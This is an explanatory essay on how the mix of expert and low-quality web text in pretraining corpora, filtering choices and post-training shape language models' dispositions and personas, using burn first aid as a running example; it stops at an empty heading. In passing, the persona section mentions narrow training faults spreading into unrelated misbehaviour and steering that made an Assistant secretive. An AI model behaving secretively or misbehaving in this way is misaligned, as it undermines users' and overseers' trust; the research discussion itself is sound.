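# How expert and low-quality web text shapes the dispositions of language models

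## How a model learns from text by many authors

A large language model is a computer program that estimates how likely each possible piece of text is to come next in a passage. Developers train it on trillions of words, largely gathered from the public web, by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions improve. Surgeons wrote some of those words, as did people selling supplements and people who post mainly to annoy others. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that have been trained further, and researchers disagree about how much this mixture of authors still affects their answers. One possibility is that a model learns several whole characters from the text, some careful and some careless, and that training or circumstance determines which one shapes its answers.

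### From corpus to assistant

Software first cuts the text into tokens, each a word or part of one. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) defines a language model as a function that takes a string and a token and returns the probability that this token comes next. During training the model works through real documents from its corpus, the body of text that the developers have collected, and at every position the training program checks how much probability the model gave to the token that really followed. The penalty, or loss, for a document of n tokens is

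loss = − [ log q(x₁) + log q(x₂ | x₁) + … + log q(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁) ]

where q is the model's probability for each token given everything before it. High probability on the real next token means a low loss. An algorithm then nudges the parameters in whichever direction lowers the loss, and repeats this across the corpus.

Most commercial developers don't disclose the details of how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI published everything about its Olmo 3 models, which makes them a useful example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that begins with pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and similar material. Midtraining follows, with 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, and then another 50 or 100 billion tokens teach the model to handle long documents. The result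 is a base model, which does little except continue text. Post-training turns it into an assistant through example conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning, in which answers earn rewards.

Post-training uses far fewer tokens than the earlier stages of training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 45 billion post-training tokens for the Olmo 3 family, under 1% of the total. For SmolLM3, another open model, it reports 37.5 billion, compared with 11.2 trillion in the earlier stages. But token counts understate the effort. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo, the base stages took about 47 days and post-training took about nine, partly because the team ran each post-training stage several times with different settings.

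The stages of training are not sharply separated. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) note that "midtraining" has no standard definition, and define it as any phase between pretraining and post-training that mixes specialised text with general text. They call a phase without the general text continued pretraining. Experimenters often train a finished model further in a similar way, which they call continual pretraining, because it takes far less compute than training from scratch. The Olmo team deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in its midtraining mix, so even an Olmo base model has been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text.

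A base model can already play an assistant to some extent. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe an early method in which developers put fourteen sample conversations before the user's question, and the base model continued in the same style. Post-training then adjusts the parameters so that the replies in that role suit the developer. Marks and colleagues call the character in those replies "the Assistant" and distinguish it from the computer system that produces the text.

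### A question about burns

Clarke, Maistro and Smucker included the question of whether to put ice on a burn in a contest for search engines, and classed ice as unhelpful on the basis of a hospital's web page (*Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track*). The American Burn Association's *Burn First Aid* also advises against ice and recommends running water. Bennett, Spasić and colleagues (2024) write in *Assessing the Feasibility of Using Parents' Social Media Conversations* that the treatment with scientific support is twenty minutes under cool running water. They list butter, oil, turmeric, egg white and fountain pen ink among the things caregivers have put on children's burns instead.

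Many people treat burns with ice. *Current knowledge of burn injury first aid practices and applied traditional remedies*, a review of earlier research, reports that 25.2% of 211 burn patients in New York had used it before they reached hospital. The web contains advice both for and against ice, and the contest gives a rough idea of the mixture of helpful and harmful pages. It used about a billion English pages from the uncleaned version of C4, a web collection that Google used to train a language model called T5. When the organisers ran an ordinary keyword search on their health questions, the results matched the ideal ranking of harmful pages slightly better (0.144) than the ideal ranking of helpful ones (0.122).

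Suppose a corpus contains the words "the first thing to put on a burn is" a hundred times, followed by "water" seventy times and "ice" thirty times. If the model gives "water" a probability of q and "ice" the rest, its total loss on those words is −70 log q − 30 log(1 − q). This is smallest at q = 0.7, where it is about 61. A model that gave "water", the medically correct answer, a probability of 99% would have a loss of about 139, more than twice as high. The formula has no term for whether an answer is correct or whether its author knew anything about burns.

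The text around a sentence can still help the model predict its words. If every "ice" in the example followed a chatty forum greeting and every "water" followed the heading of a hospital leaflet, a model that could tell the two contexts apart would bring its loss close to zero. Working out what sort of person is writing therefore lowers the model's loss, which is why Marks and colleagues say that predicting a forum thread requires simulating its participants, including their goals, styles and dispositions.

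Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, found that small models trained from scratch on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions favoured the correct ones when the errors were random, but not when the errors all followed one false rule. The corpus held 5,000 mathematics problems, each solved once correctly and once wrongly. The study measured how much probability a model put on the correct solution, as a share of the total for that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A model that merely copied frequencies would score 50%. A model of 86 million parameters scored 59% with random errors and 48.8% with errors that followed the rule, and the small shortfall arose because the wrong solutions were shorter. This contrast held in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters. When solutions that followed the false rule outnumbered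 correct ones by 60 to 40, the model preferred the false version in 72% of pairs.

Folk medicine looks more like the false rule than like random error, since the people who recommend ice all recommend the same thing. But Krestnikov found one exception, a consistent false rule that spoiled only the first multiplication in a derivation. The models still favored the correct solution in that case (55.6%), and nobody has explained why. The comparison is also limited because these are very small models doing mostly school mathematics, while the web surrounds a medical claim with other claims that may support or undermine it. Still, the experiment shows that next-token training does not always filter out falsehood by itself.

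A model can also give a false answer without having learned it from false text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) accept that base models may replicate errors in their corpus, but prove that a base model which fits its corpus well will produce some errors even if every training sentence is true. For example, no pattern connects a person to a birthday, so if 20% of the birthdays in the corpus occur exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Researchers therefore have to rule out this cause before attributing a model's false answer to bad web pages.

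### Three things to learn from a page about ice

From a page that recommends ice for burns, a model may learn, falsely, that ice is good for them. It may learn that some people believe this, which is true and worth knowing. Burns nurses know a great deal about what such people believe, and their advice is no worse for it. Or the model may acquire a tendency to talk as those people do.

The three are hard to tell apart from a single answer. If a document begins "hun, when my lad burned his hand my nan always said to grab some", then "ice" is a good continuation, and a base model makes no medical error by supplying it. It is a problem if the model answers in the same voice when somebody asks a plain question and wants a correct reply.

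*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model's answer can depend on the document in its prompt. The study collected 81 health questions and 920 pairs of contradictory web documents, and had models answer yes or no. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small assistant model from Meta, was right 77.9% of the time with no document and 37.8% with the wrong one. OpenAI's GPT-4o went from 77.5% with no document to 64.5% with the wrong one and 97.5% with the right one. Some of the change comes from instruction-following, because the prompt told the models to answer from the document. The correct answer was also "no" in 73.5% of cases, so a program that always printed "no" would have scored nearly as well as either model did without documents. Even so, a model that answers correctly without a document and wrongly with a misleading one still contains the correct information.

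### Expert text and low-quality text

Expert text here means text whose claims agree with what specialists in the subject accept, whatever the author's credentials. "Low-quality" is less clearly defined. Researchers have used it for text that is inaccurate, shallow, hostile, or written to catch attention, and these traits occur together less often than one might expect.

A page's tone, accuracy and depth can vary independently. For a burn, "Oh you poor thing! Pop some ice on it for half an hour and you'll be right as rain" is kind but wrong, while "Ice? Did you sleep through first aid, you muppet? Cool tap, twenty minutes" is rude but correct. A page headed "Doctors are BEGGING you to stop doing this to burns" may give sound instructions, and "water, not ice" is accurate but doesn't tell the reader how long to keep the burn under the tap. Zhang and colleagues collected pairs of real documents,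 including one pair on whether coffee can help with weight loss. The document they count as correct, on the evidence of a meta-analysis, reads like an advertisement for green coffee, while the incorrect one scoffs at the idea in the tone of a sensible sceptic.

Clarke and colleagues dealt with this by having assessors separately judge each page's usefulness, stance on the treatment, and credibility. They ranked wrong pages that look highly credible last, below wrong pages that look dubious and well below useless pages. Quality filters, the programs developers use to choose web pages for a corpus, often combine all these qualities into one score. Readers therefore learn very little from a reported effect of "junk" text unless they know which of the four kinds the study used.

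### Disposition and persona

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way across many situations, such as agreeing with any false belief a user expresses. Researchers can measure a disposition by counting responses. For example, if they ask a model with no assigned role the question about ice in two hundred ways, the share of answers that recommend ice measures one narrow disposition.

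Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) complain in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* that the field uses the word "persona" widely but vaguely. They define a persona as whatever persists across the documents of one speaker, such as traits, values and style. By this definition, a person who writes formally at work and casually to friends has one persona, because the persona and the situation together predict the behaviour. In a model, a persona is a set of traits, beliefs and style that the model has learned to reproduce together, as if they belonged to one speaker.

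Saying that a model has a persona is a stronger claim than saying it has a disposition. Suppose that extra training on pages about ice makes a model recommend ice more often. The training may have changed only what the model has learned about ice. If the model also starts to recommend butter, express distrust of doctors and call its users "hun", though none of the new pages did any of that, then these behaviors seem connected, and a persona becomes the better explanation. Other researchers use "persona" for a role that a prompt assigns ("you are a pirate") or for a chatbot's tone of voice, so their results may not apply here.

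### From the page to the Assistant's answer

Showing that web text shaped an assistant requires tracing its influence from the corpus into the model's internal representation, then into what the base model writes, and through post-training into what the Assistant says. The explanation fails if the influence stops at any of these steps. For example, the corpus may be full of pages about ice while the Assistant still recommends water every time.

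Hardly anyone outside a model's developer can measure what its pretraining corpus contains. With access to the text, it should be easy to count the pages or have a classifier estimate what they contain. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) checked what developers disclosed about pretraining for 41 model releases. Only three met its criterion for describing which subject areas the text came from, and none of the 27 that included a model's parameters without its data did. The other 14 included enough for an outsider to reproduce the data, which is why so much of the research relies on a few fully open families like Olmo.

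To study what a model represents, researchers look at its activations, the numbers it computes on its way to a prediction. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from the activations, such as whether a statement is true. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) note that such probes work even though nobody labelled the model's training text as true or false. They hypothesize that truthful authors share other features and that the model represents these authors as a group. A probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use steering, which means adding a direction to the activations and observing the output. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which injecting internal features that respond to sarcasm or secrecy in human writing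 made the Assistant sarcastic or secretive.

Testing a base model's behaviour requires many prompts and contexts, since a prompt that opens like a forum post should produce different answers from one that opens like a leaflet. An experiment that changes only the corpus, as Krestnikov did with the mathematics problems, is better still. It connects text to behaviour directly, without examining the model's internals, but it leaves open whether a persona or a simple change of fact caused the behaviour.

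Post-training can undo or hide what a model learned in pretraining. Kalai and colleagues note that it reduces common misconceptions and belief in conspiracy theories. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions on judging who wrote a text and on judging truth, using pairs of statements about facts such as whether Bokaro is in India. It concludes that post-training changes how a model turns what it represents into answers. The effect was uneven, and answers about miscellaneous facts hardly changed. A finding about a base model or a probe therefore needs a separate test before it can be applied to the Assistant.

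A good score also doesn't show where the Assistant's answers come from. On health questions from the same series of contests, Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada (2025), in *Evaluating search engines and large language models for answering health questions*, found that language models were right about 80% of the time and search engines 50 to 70%. This gap is weak evidence that the models had sorted good pages from bad, because the search engines often fell short by returning results that did not address the question, and the models' accuracy varied with the wording of the prompt. Minder and colleagues used a cleaner design. They pretrained several models on text that differed in one respect, gave all of them identical post-training, and compared the resulting assistants.

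## Measuring how much expert and low-quality text a corpus holds

A corpus can hold trillions of words, too many for people to read, so researchers start with a random sample of documents. People or a large language model label each document by type (such as a blog post or product page), subject and quality. Researchers then train a small classifier on those labels and run it over the whole corpus. They compare its output with new human labels to judge how reliable the totals are.

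Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA followed these steps in *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024). Annotators labelled 25,000 documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that most open corpora draw on. The resulting classifiers matched the human labels on 23,000 further documents 79.5% of the time for type and 83% for quality.

Even a much better classifier can badly misjudge how common a rare kind of text is. Suppose that 1% of documents are academic papers, and that a classifier recognises 90% of them but also mistakes 2% of all other documents for papers. The share it reports is

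measured share = (0.01 × 0.90) + (0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.029

This is nearly three times the true share, although the classifier is right about 98% of all documents. An auditor who has measured both error rates on human-labelled documents can work backwards:

true share = (measured share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Some newer audits include no human check. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, had a 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model label web pages, and trained classifiers about 3,000 times smaller to imitate it. The classifiers agreed with Llama on the subject of 93.5% of pages and the format of 91.8%, counting only pages where Llama was at least 75% confident. Agreement fell to 80.5% for the format they handled worst. These figures measure how well the classifiers copy Llama, not how often Llama is right.

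### Documents and tokens

The share of a corpus that a kind of text makes up depends on whether one counts documents or tokens. Take an invented sample of 100 pages about burns:

| Type of page | Documents | Tokens per document | Share of documents | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | 90 | 200 | 90% | 48% |
| Hospital leaflet | 9 | 800 | 9% | 19% |
| Medical review | 1 | 12,000 | 1% | 32% |

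Real documents differ even more in length. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) reports a median of 244 tokens per document for a web corpus and 77,297 for a corpus of books, so a typical book has as many tokens as 317 typical web pages.

Token shares better indicate how much a kind of text contributes to training, because the loss is a sum over tokens. Document counts are more useful for estimating how many different people recommend ice, since the review in the example supplies a third of the tokens but is only one source.

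Developers also mix web pages with other material and repeat some of the text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes a mixture in which English web pages and code each supply 35% of the training tokens, and scientific and technical documents supply 24%. The model was trained on the English web pages 1.5 times on average and on the code 2.3 times. If the developers repeated all the English web pages equally, a kind of text that makes up 10% of those pages would make up about 3.5% of the training tokens.

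### What the audits found

Parmar and colleagues ran their classifiers over all of the more than 90 Common Crawl snapshots up to August 2023. Homepages, news articles and blogs made up over 65% of documents. Conversations were scarce, and finance, law and science were among the rarest subjects. Science, health and law had some of the highest proportions of documents rated "high quality", while most pages from online communities were rated "low".

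Those ratings are weak evidence of accuracy. The annotators' instructions defined high-quality text as grammatical, coherent and complete, with useful content. Text was low quality if it was ungrammatical, incoherent, more than half boilerplate, or contained anything profane or toxic. Under these rules, a well-edited article that wrongly recommends ice for burns could rate high, while a forum reply with correct advice could rate low because it insults the reader.

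Wettig and colleagues sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text into 24 subjects and 24 formats, a scheme they call WebOrganizer. Personal blogs were the largest format, at 22.9% of tokens. Comment sections and discussion forums made up 8.3%, counted together because the labelling model could not reliably separate them. Academic writing made up 2.7% and question-and-answer forums 0.8%. The formats closest to NVIDIA's three big classes (blogs, news, product pages and "about" pages) made up about 46%, well below the 65% in NVIDIA's audit. But the two audits used different categories, and Wettig and colleagues had first removed duplicates and badly formed pages.

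Format is only a rough sign of expertise. Nurses who treat burns post on forums, and the academic category includes student theses. Later taxonomies therefore record more about each page. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), Essential AI labelled 24 trillion tokens by topic, format, complexity and quality. Simple filters on those labels produced a medical collection that performed 8.6% better than the best existing one.

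In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) used the most detailed scheme so far, labelling three billion documents on 18 properties, including depth of reasoning, intended audience and commercial bias. They found large differences between sources in the same language. Among German PDF documents, 21.4% were rated "excellent" for writing and presentation, compared with 2.4% of German web pages, and 7.4% were rated high for educational value, compared with 0.6%. An audit that covers only web pages may therefore miss much of a corpus's best-written text. The reference for these labels was again a model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and Idahl and colleagues warn that their labelling models may share its errors.

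Books, another source of long and edited text, have nearly disappeared from open corpora. Freeburg traces the decline from roughly 15% of the Pile, a popular collection from 2020, to 4.5% of the mixture for Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023 and 0.2% of the Dolma collection in 2024. Dolma's latest version has no books source.

### How quality filters choose pages

Developers train on only a fraction of the pages they crawl, so the filter that selects them can matter as much as the web itself. For GPT-2, in 2019, OpenAI collected pages whose links had received at least three upvotes on Reddit. Sharoff (2020), in *Know thy corpus!*, ran a genre classifier on a public replica of that corpus. It labelled 42% of the replica as argument, such as opinion columns and political blogs, compared with 19% of a plain crawl of British websites. Advertising fell from 11% in the plain crawl to 2% in the replica,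 but reference material also fell, from 8% to under 1%. Part of the difference may come from date and country, since the British crawl dates from 2005. Still, people vote for pages that interest them, so it is unsurprising that many of those pages contain arguments.

Classifiers have since replaced votes. FineWeb-Edu's developers had a large Llama model rate the educational value of sample pages, trained a small model to predict those ratings, and kept the pages that scored above a threshold. The DCLM filter uses pairs of neighbouring words to score each page by its resemblance to a reference collection, mostly conversations with GPT-4, so it favours pages that read like a chatbot's answers.

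Wettig and colleagues applied each filter to their 200 billion tokens and kept the top 30 billion. The table shows what share of the tokens some formats held before and after, in per cent:

| Format | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Product pages | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Neutral reference articles | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
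| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |

Before filtering, the corpus held about three tokens of comments and forum threads for every token of academic writing. The FineWeb-Edu filter cuts this to less than half a token, while the DCLM filter leaves it at two and a half. Two developers who both filter the same crawl for "quality" could therefore end up with ratios that differ more than fivefold. If the mixture of authors shapes a model's personas, the choice of filter is one of the larger decisions a developer makes about those personas.

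Much of FineWeb-Edu's benefit comes from the mix of subjects and formats it selects. When Wettig and colleagues copied that mix but drew pages at random within each subject and format, small models trained on the result kept 84% of the filter's average gain across nine tests of knowledge and reasoning. The same procedure kept only 35% of the DCLM filter's gain, so the DCLM filter depends more on which individual pages it selects.

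Reflection's pipeline for Beam shows how filtering works in late 2026. It began with about 101 trillion tokens of English web text. Removing near-duplicates left 47 trillion, hand-written rules cut that to 15 trillion, and a quality classifier reduced it to 6.7 trillion, or about 7% of the original. Reflection then upsampled the best-scoring pages (raised their share of the corpus) by showing the model some of them about twice.

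Reflection trained its own classifier after testing two older ones, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, on a small set of pages that its staff had labelled good or bad. Each score is the chance that a classifier ranks a random good page above a random bad one, so guessing gives 0.5. DCLM scored 0.65, FineWeb-Edu 0.52 and Reflection's classifier 0.91. The staff had chosen difficult pages, including well-written ones on taboo subjects. On a natural sample of web pages, DCLM scored 0.60, FineWeb-Edu 0.66 and Reflection's classifier 0.95. This second comparison favours Reflection, because the same language model labelled the sample and supplied its classifier's training examples.

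The company mainly compared the classifiers in another way, by training small models on pages ranked by each one and measuring how well the models predicted other web text. With DCLM's ranking, reaching the same result took 1.35 times as much computation on average. "Quality" in this sense means usefulness for prediction, which is not directly connected to whether a page is true.

### Where the labels and filters go wrong

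Educational style is a poor measure of accuracy, because a page can explain a false belief patiently, with headings and a summary. A filter for educational tone might well drop Zhang and colleagues' correct document on coffee because it reads like an advertisement. Idahl and colleagues point out that a page can also score well on educational value when it is out of date or heavily commercial. They checked Nemotron-CC, an NVIDIA corpus that classifiers have sorted into five quality tiers, and found pages dominated by marketing even in the top tier.

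Their own scheme doesn't include factual accuracy among its 18 properties, and Wettig and colleagues list factual errors among the things WebOrganizer doesn't capture. Because expert text is partly defined by its accuracy, these audits can't measure how much of it a corpus holds. An auditor could estimate that share for one narrow question by having trained assessors read the relevant pages, as Clarke and colleagues did for their search contest. If about 30% of pages on burns recommend ice, a random sample of 400 pages would usually give an estimate within 4.5 percentage points of the true figure. Doing the same for every subject in a corpus would be far more expensive.

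Toxicity filters, which remove hostile or obscene text, can also remove careful writing about violence. Parmar and colleagues found that pages on "sensitive subjects" had the third-highest proportion of high-quality documents of any subject, but also often scored as toxic. Most were news articles, probably reports on topics such as war and protests. A filter that drops every page above a toxicity threshold would remove many of these articles along with the abuse.

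Other filters favour formal prose. Freeburg describes a rule in C4, Google's cleaned web corpus, that kept only lines ending in terminal punctuation. The rule was meant to remove menus and fragments, but it also deletes headings and would delete a surgeon's forum reply typed without a full stop. Another common method scores text by how predictable it is to a small language model trained on Wikipedia. Idahl and colleagues note that this method gives good scores to fluent nonsense and poor scores to useful conversation and technical writing. Parmar and colleagues used a similar filter, which largely matched their classifier in rating documents as high or low quality. Since both methods favour polished text, this match is weak evidence that either one detects knowledge.

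Simple filtering rules can remove much of a corpus's technical writing. One of NVIDIA's rules discards pages in which more than a quarter of the characters are neither letters nor digits, which could include a page full of equations. Reflection applied a standard set of such rules to the mathematics, science and code pages it had chosen for Beam, and found that they would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens, about 1.8 trillion. It therefore separates technical pages from other pages before filtering and gives each group its own rules.

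### Sites that keep AI crawlers out

Some pages never reach a filter because their owners don't want AI companies to collect them. Owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask named crawlers, the programs that download pages, to stay away. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared these files on reputable news sites and misinformation sites. Among sites with such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The reputable sites named an average of 15.5 AI crawlers, and the misinformation sites named 0.77. Archived copies show that reputable sites rapidly added crawlers to their lists between September 2023 and May 2025.

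This could make a crawl less accurate even if nobody publishes more misinformation. Suppose 80 of every 100 news pages come from reputable sites and 20 from misinformation sites, and that a crawler obeys blocks at the rates above. It would collect 32 reputable pages and about 18 misinformation pages, so misinformation would rise from 20% of the collection to 36%. The real change is probably smaller, because a site that blocks one AI crawler may admit another, and a crawler can ignore the file.

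The comparison also covers only news, which made up 9% of tokens in WebOrganizer's corpus, and it measures what sites request rather than what corpora contain. Developers can still use copies of pages collected before the blocks, or buy text from other companies. Reflection, for example, got its web pages partly from Common Crawl and partly from third-party providers, so its training data might still include articles from a newspaper that blocked one company's crawler, if another company's crawler had collected them.

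## What to expect of a model trained on authors who disagree

Once an auditor has estimated how much of a corpus comes from experts, the next job is to predict what a model will do with the mixture. Probability theory gives a starting point. Suppose every passage has an author of some type z, such as "expert" or "non-expert". The probability of the next words is then

p(next | context) = Σ_z p(z | context) × p(next | context, z)

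The model's prediction is an average of what each type of author would write next, with more weight on the types most likely to have written the text so far.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula, with z standing for a speaker's emotions, beliefs and goals, and calls base models "persona mixture models". A model that predicted its corpus perfectly would have to match this average, even if nothing inside it resembled a list of authors. *R²A* (2026) presents a method for matching personas to tasks. It likewise splits a model's behaviour into selecting a persona and acting it out, and notes that a network need not do these in separate parts.

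### The burns example in numbers

Suppose experts write 30% of the text about burns and recommend water 95% of the time. Everyone else recommends water 40% of the time and ice otherwise. If nothing in the prompt hints at who is writing, then

p(water) = 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.565

Now put the question after a phrase like "partial-thickness burn", and suppose experts use that phrase four times as often as other people. The odds that an expert is writing rise from 30:70 to 120:70, which is a probability of about 63%, so

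p(water) = 0.63 × 0.95 + 0.37 × 0.40 ≈ 0.75

If the question follows "hun" instead, and non-experts use that word four times as often as experts, the chance that the writer is an expert drops to about 10% and the probability of "water" drops to 0.45, so "ice" becomes the most probable answer. Any cue that non-experts write about twice as often as experts would be enough to make "ice" the most probable answer. The model has the same information about burns in all three cases.

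The model's own words also become part of the context. Suppose it has just answered another health question that, like the burn question, non-experts get wrong 60% of the time and experts 5% of the time. A wrong answer is evidence of a non-expert author, so after giving one the model should recommend water for a burn only 42% of the time. After a right answer it should do so 68% of the time. A model that had learned only how often each answer appears would recommend water 56.5% of the time in both cases. A persona differs from a collection of separate facts because it links answers to unrelated questions in this way.

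People can be expert in one subject and wrong about another. A burns nurse may believe nonsense about investments, so a model's good answer about burns is little evidence that its next answer, about shares, will be good. How strongly a model's answers should correlate across subjects therefore depends on which beliefs tend to occur together in the people who wrote its training text. An audit of subjects and formats doesn't measure that.

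To check how closely real models match the mixture of human speakers, Kang and colleagues compared seven base models with their post-trained versions on five collections of conversations. The base models gave human replies about as much probability as their own, as a good copy of the mixture should. The post-trained models gave their own replies far more probability than human ones. Kang and colleagues argue that post-training makes a model's personality largely independent of the context. For example, if post-training fixed the chance of answering as an expert at 90%, the assistant would recommend water 89.5% of the time, both to nurses and to people who write "hun". But their comparison doesn't establish this independence, because post-training could also produce the same result by narrowing a model's choice of words while leaving several personas available.

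### When a model can beat its authors

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model that perfectly reproduces the average of several authors, all answering the same questions, can't be better than the best of them. However, users can move away from that average by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens. At a temperature near zero, the model nearly always gives its most likely answer, which amounts to holding a vote among the authors it learned from.

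Voting works well when the authors make different mistakes. In the prompt with "hun", water has a probability of 0.45. If ice, butter and egg white shared the remaining 0.55 equally, each would have about 0.18, and a model at zero temperature would always recommend water, even though most of the authors it imitates are wrong. If ice has all of the 0.55, the model always recommends ice. Lowering the temperature to zero raises accuracy from 45% to 100% when the errors are scattered, but reduces it to 0% when the authors share a misconception. Krestnikov's mathematics experiment showed a similar contrast.

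Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained small models on the written moves of online games, using only players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models both played at around 1500. The 1500 model did not surpass the players it was trained on. In common positions, stronger groups of players varied less in their choice of move, and the researchers think this is why voting stopped helping. Most of the gain came from a minority of positions, which fits the idea that the vote removes occasional blunders.

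In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with facts about fictional people and places. They simulated 100 authors who each knew 20% of the facts and made separate, random mistakes about the rest. A small language model trained on these authors' text answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always chose the most likely answer.

They also describe how a model could avoid shared misconceptions if people wrote mostly about what they know. Suppose burns nurses make up 5% of the population and are as accurate as the experts above. If everyone wrote equally often about burns, water would have a probability of 0.43 and ice would win the vote. If the nurses wrote half of all the text about burns, water would have a probability of 0.68 and win. Abreu and colleagues found that models became more accurate as the simulated authors kept more strictly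 to their own subjects. With enough authors, accuracy was nearly perfect, although each author knew at most a tenth of the facts. But the experiment, as they describe it, still generated each author's mistakes separately, so it doesn't show that a model would overcome a mistake that all the non-experts share.

A model can sometimes answer a question that none of the authors it was trained on could, by combining what they know. Abreu and colleagues asked a one-billion-parameter model questions that required two facts known to different authors. It got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it got over 60% right.

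### Authors, simulators and roles

So far, the author types have been a device for calculation. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) makes the stronger claim that models sometimes internally represent an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations affect what the models write next.

Andreas demonstrated this with a toy encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 short articles without author labels. Halfway through an article, a probe could identify the type of author from the network's activations 98% of the time. When Andreas started the network in the average internal state for one type of author, 89% of its output matched that type.

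Andreas discusses a similar result with real text. Researchers trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings, yet one of its internal units predicted whether a review was favourable with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the model write praise or complaints. However, liking a product is a much simpler trait than trusting doctors, and the authors in the toy encyclopedia were unusually tidy.

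On this view, only the authors a base model imitates have beliefs, and the context determines which of them it is imitating. So it makes no sense to ask whether the model as a whole believes that ice is good for burns.

*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, extends the idea to anything a model can imitate. It calls the model a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra, and compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern people but don't have their goals. According to janus, pretraining rewards realistic answers, which are wrong wherever the imitated person would be wrong, so a better predictor can imitate a fool as readily as an expert. If that is right, making a base model larger won't by itself stop it from recommending ice after a badly informed prompt, and may make it imitate the misinformed author more faithfully.

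*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares a chatbot to an improvising actor, and uses the game of twenty questions to show that the actor hasn't settled on a part in advance. A user asks the chatbot to think of an object, questions it, and then asks what the object was. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers, unless it wrote the object down in hidden notes first. The paper argues that a conversation similarly leaves many characters open, and each new sentence rules some out.

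Regenerating a wrong answer several times also helps to explain the error. Shanahan and colleagues expect a model that is making something up to give many different answers, and a model that has learned a falsehood to keep giving the same one. Under the mixture formula, the model could also switch between two stable answers, water in a clinical style and ice in a chatty one. A tester would have to use an ordinary sampling temperature to see these differences, because near zero the model gives the same answer whatever the cause. Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models, and they warn that post-training may make the simulator harder to distinguish from its characters.

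### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah's persona selection model, published in February 2026, applies these ideas to finished assistants. It makes two claims:

1. In pretraining, a model learns to simulate many personas, based on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its corpus.
2. Post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, and users of the finished system are mostly dealing with that persona.

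Marks and colleagues predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give the reply it contains. They expect the Assistant to become more like that character, and use this to explain why training on one narrow fault can cause misbehaviour in unrelated areas.

In the strictest version of this idea, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. In the burns example, one correct answer would raise the probability of an expert from 30% to 50%, and five correct answers to different questions would raise it to about 97%. A little post-training could then have a large effect, because it would only have to identify a character that the model can already play. Marks and colleagues think this version is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

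The Assistant also need not come from a single author. Minder and colleagues describe the view that post-training assembles it from fragments of many speakers, and they worry that the result could be a patchwork with values nobody intended. Such an Assistant might combine a nurse's knowledge of burns with a supplement seller's opinion of vitamins.

Contradictions within a single answer are hard to reconcile with this account. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that the equation was correct, told the user it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was correct. Marks and colleagues suggest that the underlying model had learned two incompatible things about the Assistant: that it answers "no" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions and that it is knowledgeable. They compare this to an actor given inconsistent stage directions.

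A persona may explain the error, but a habit of answering "no" would explain it without one. The simple mixture account doesn't predict the error, because if each document has one consistent author, a model should contradict itself mainly between conversations and rarely from one sentence to the next.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their theory is. They expect that much more post-training could make assistants less like any persona in the corpus, although they hadn't noticed this during 2025. An essay called *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (ASI is superintelligent AI) accepts that traits such as helpfulness are fairly easy to select, but calls the theory an incomplete description of present and future systems and a risky basis for a safety plan.

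### Rival explanations

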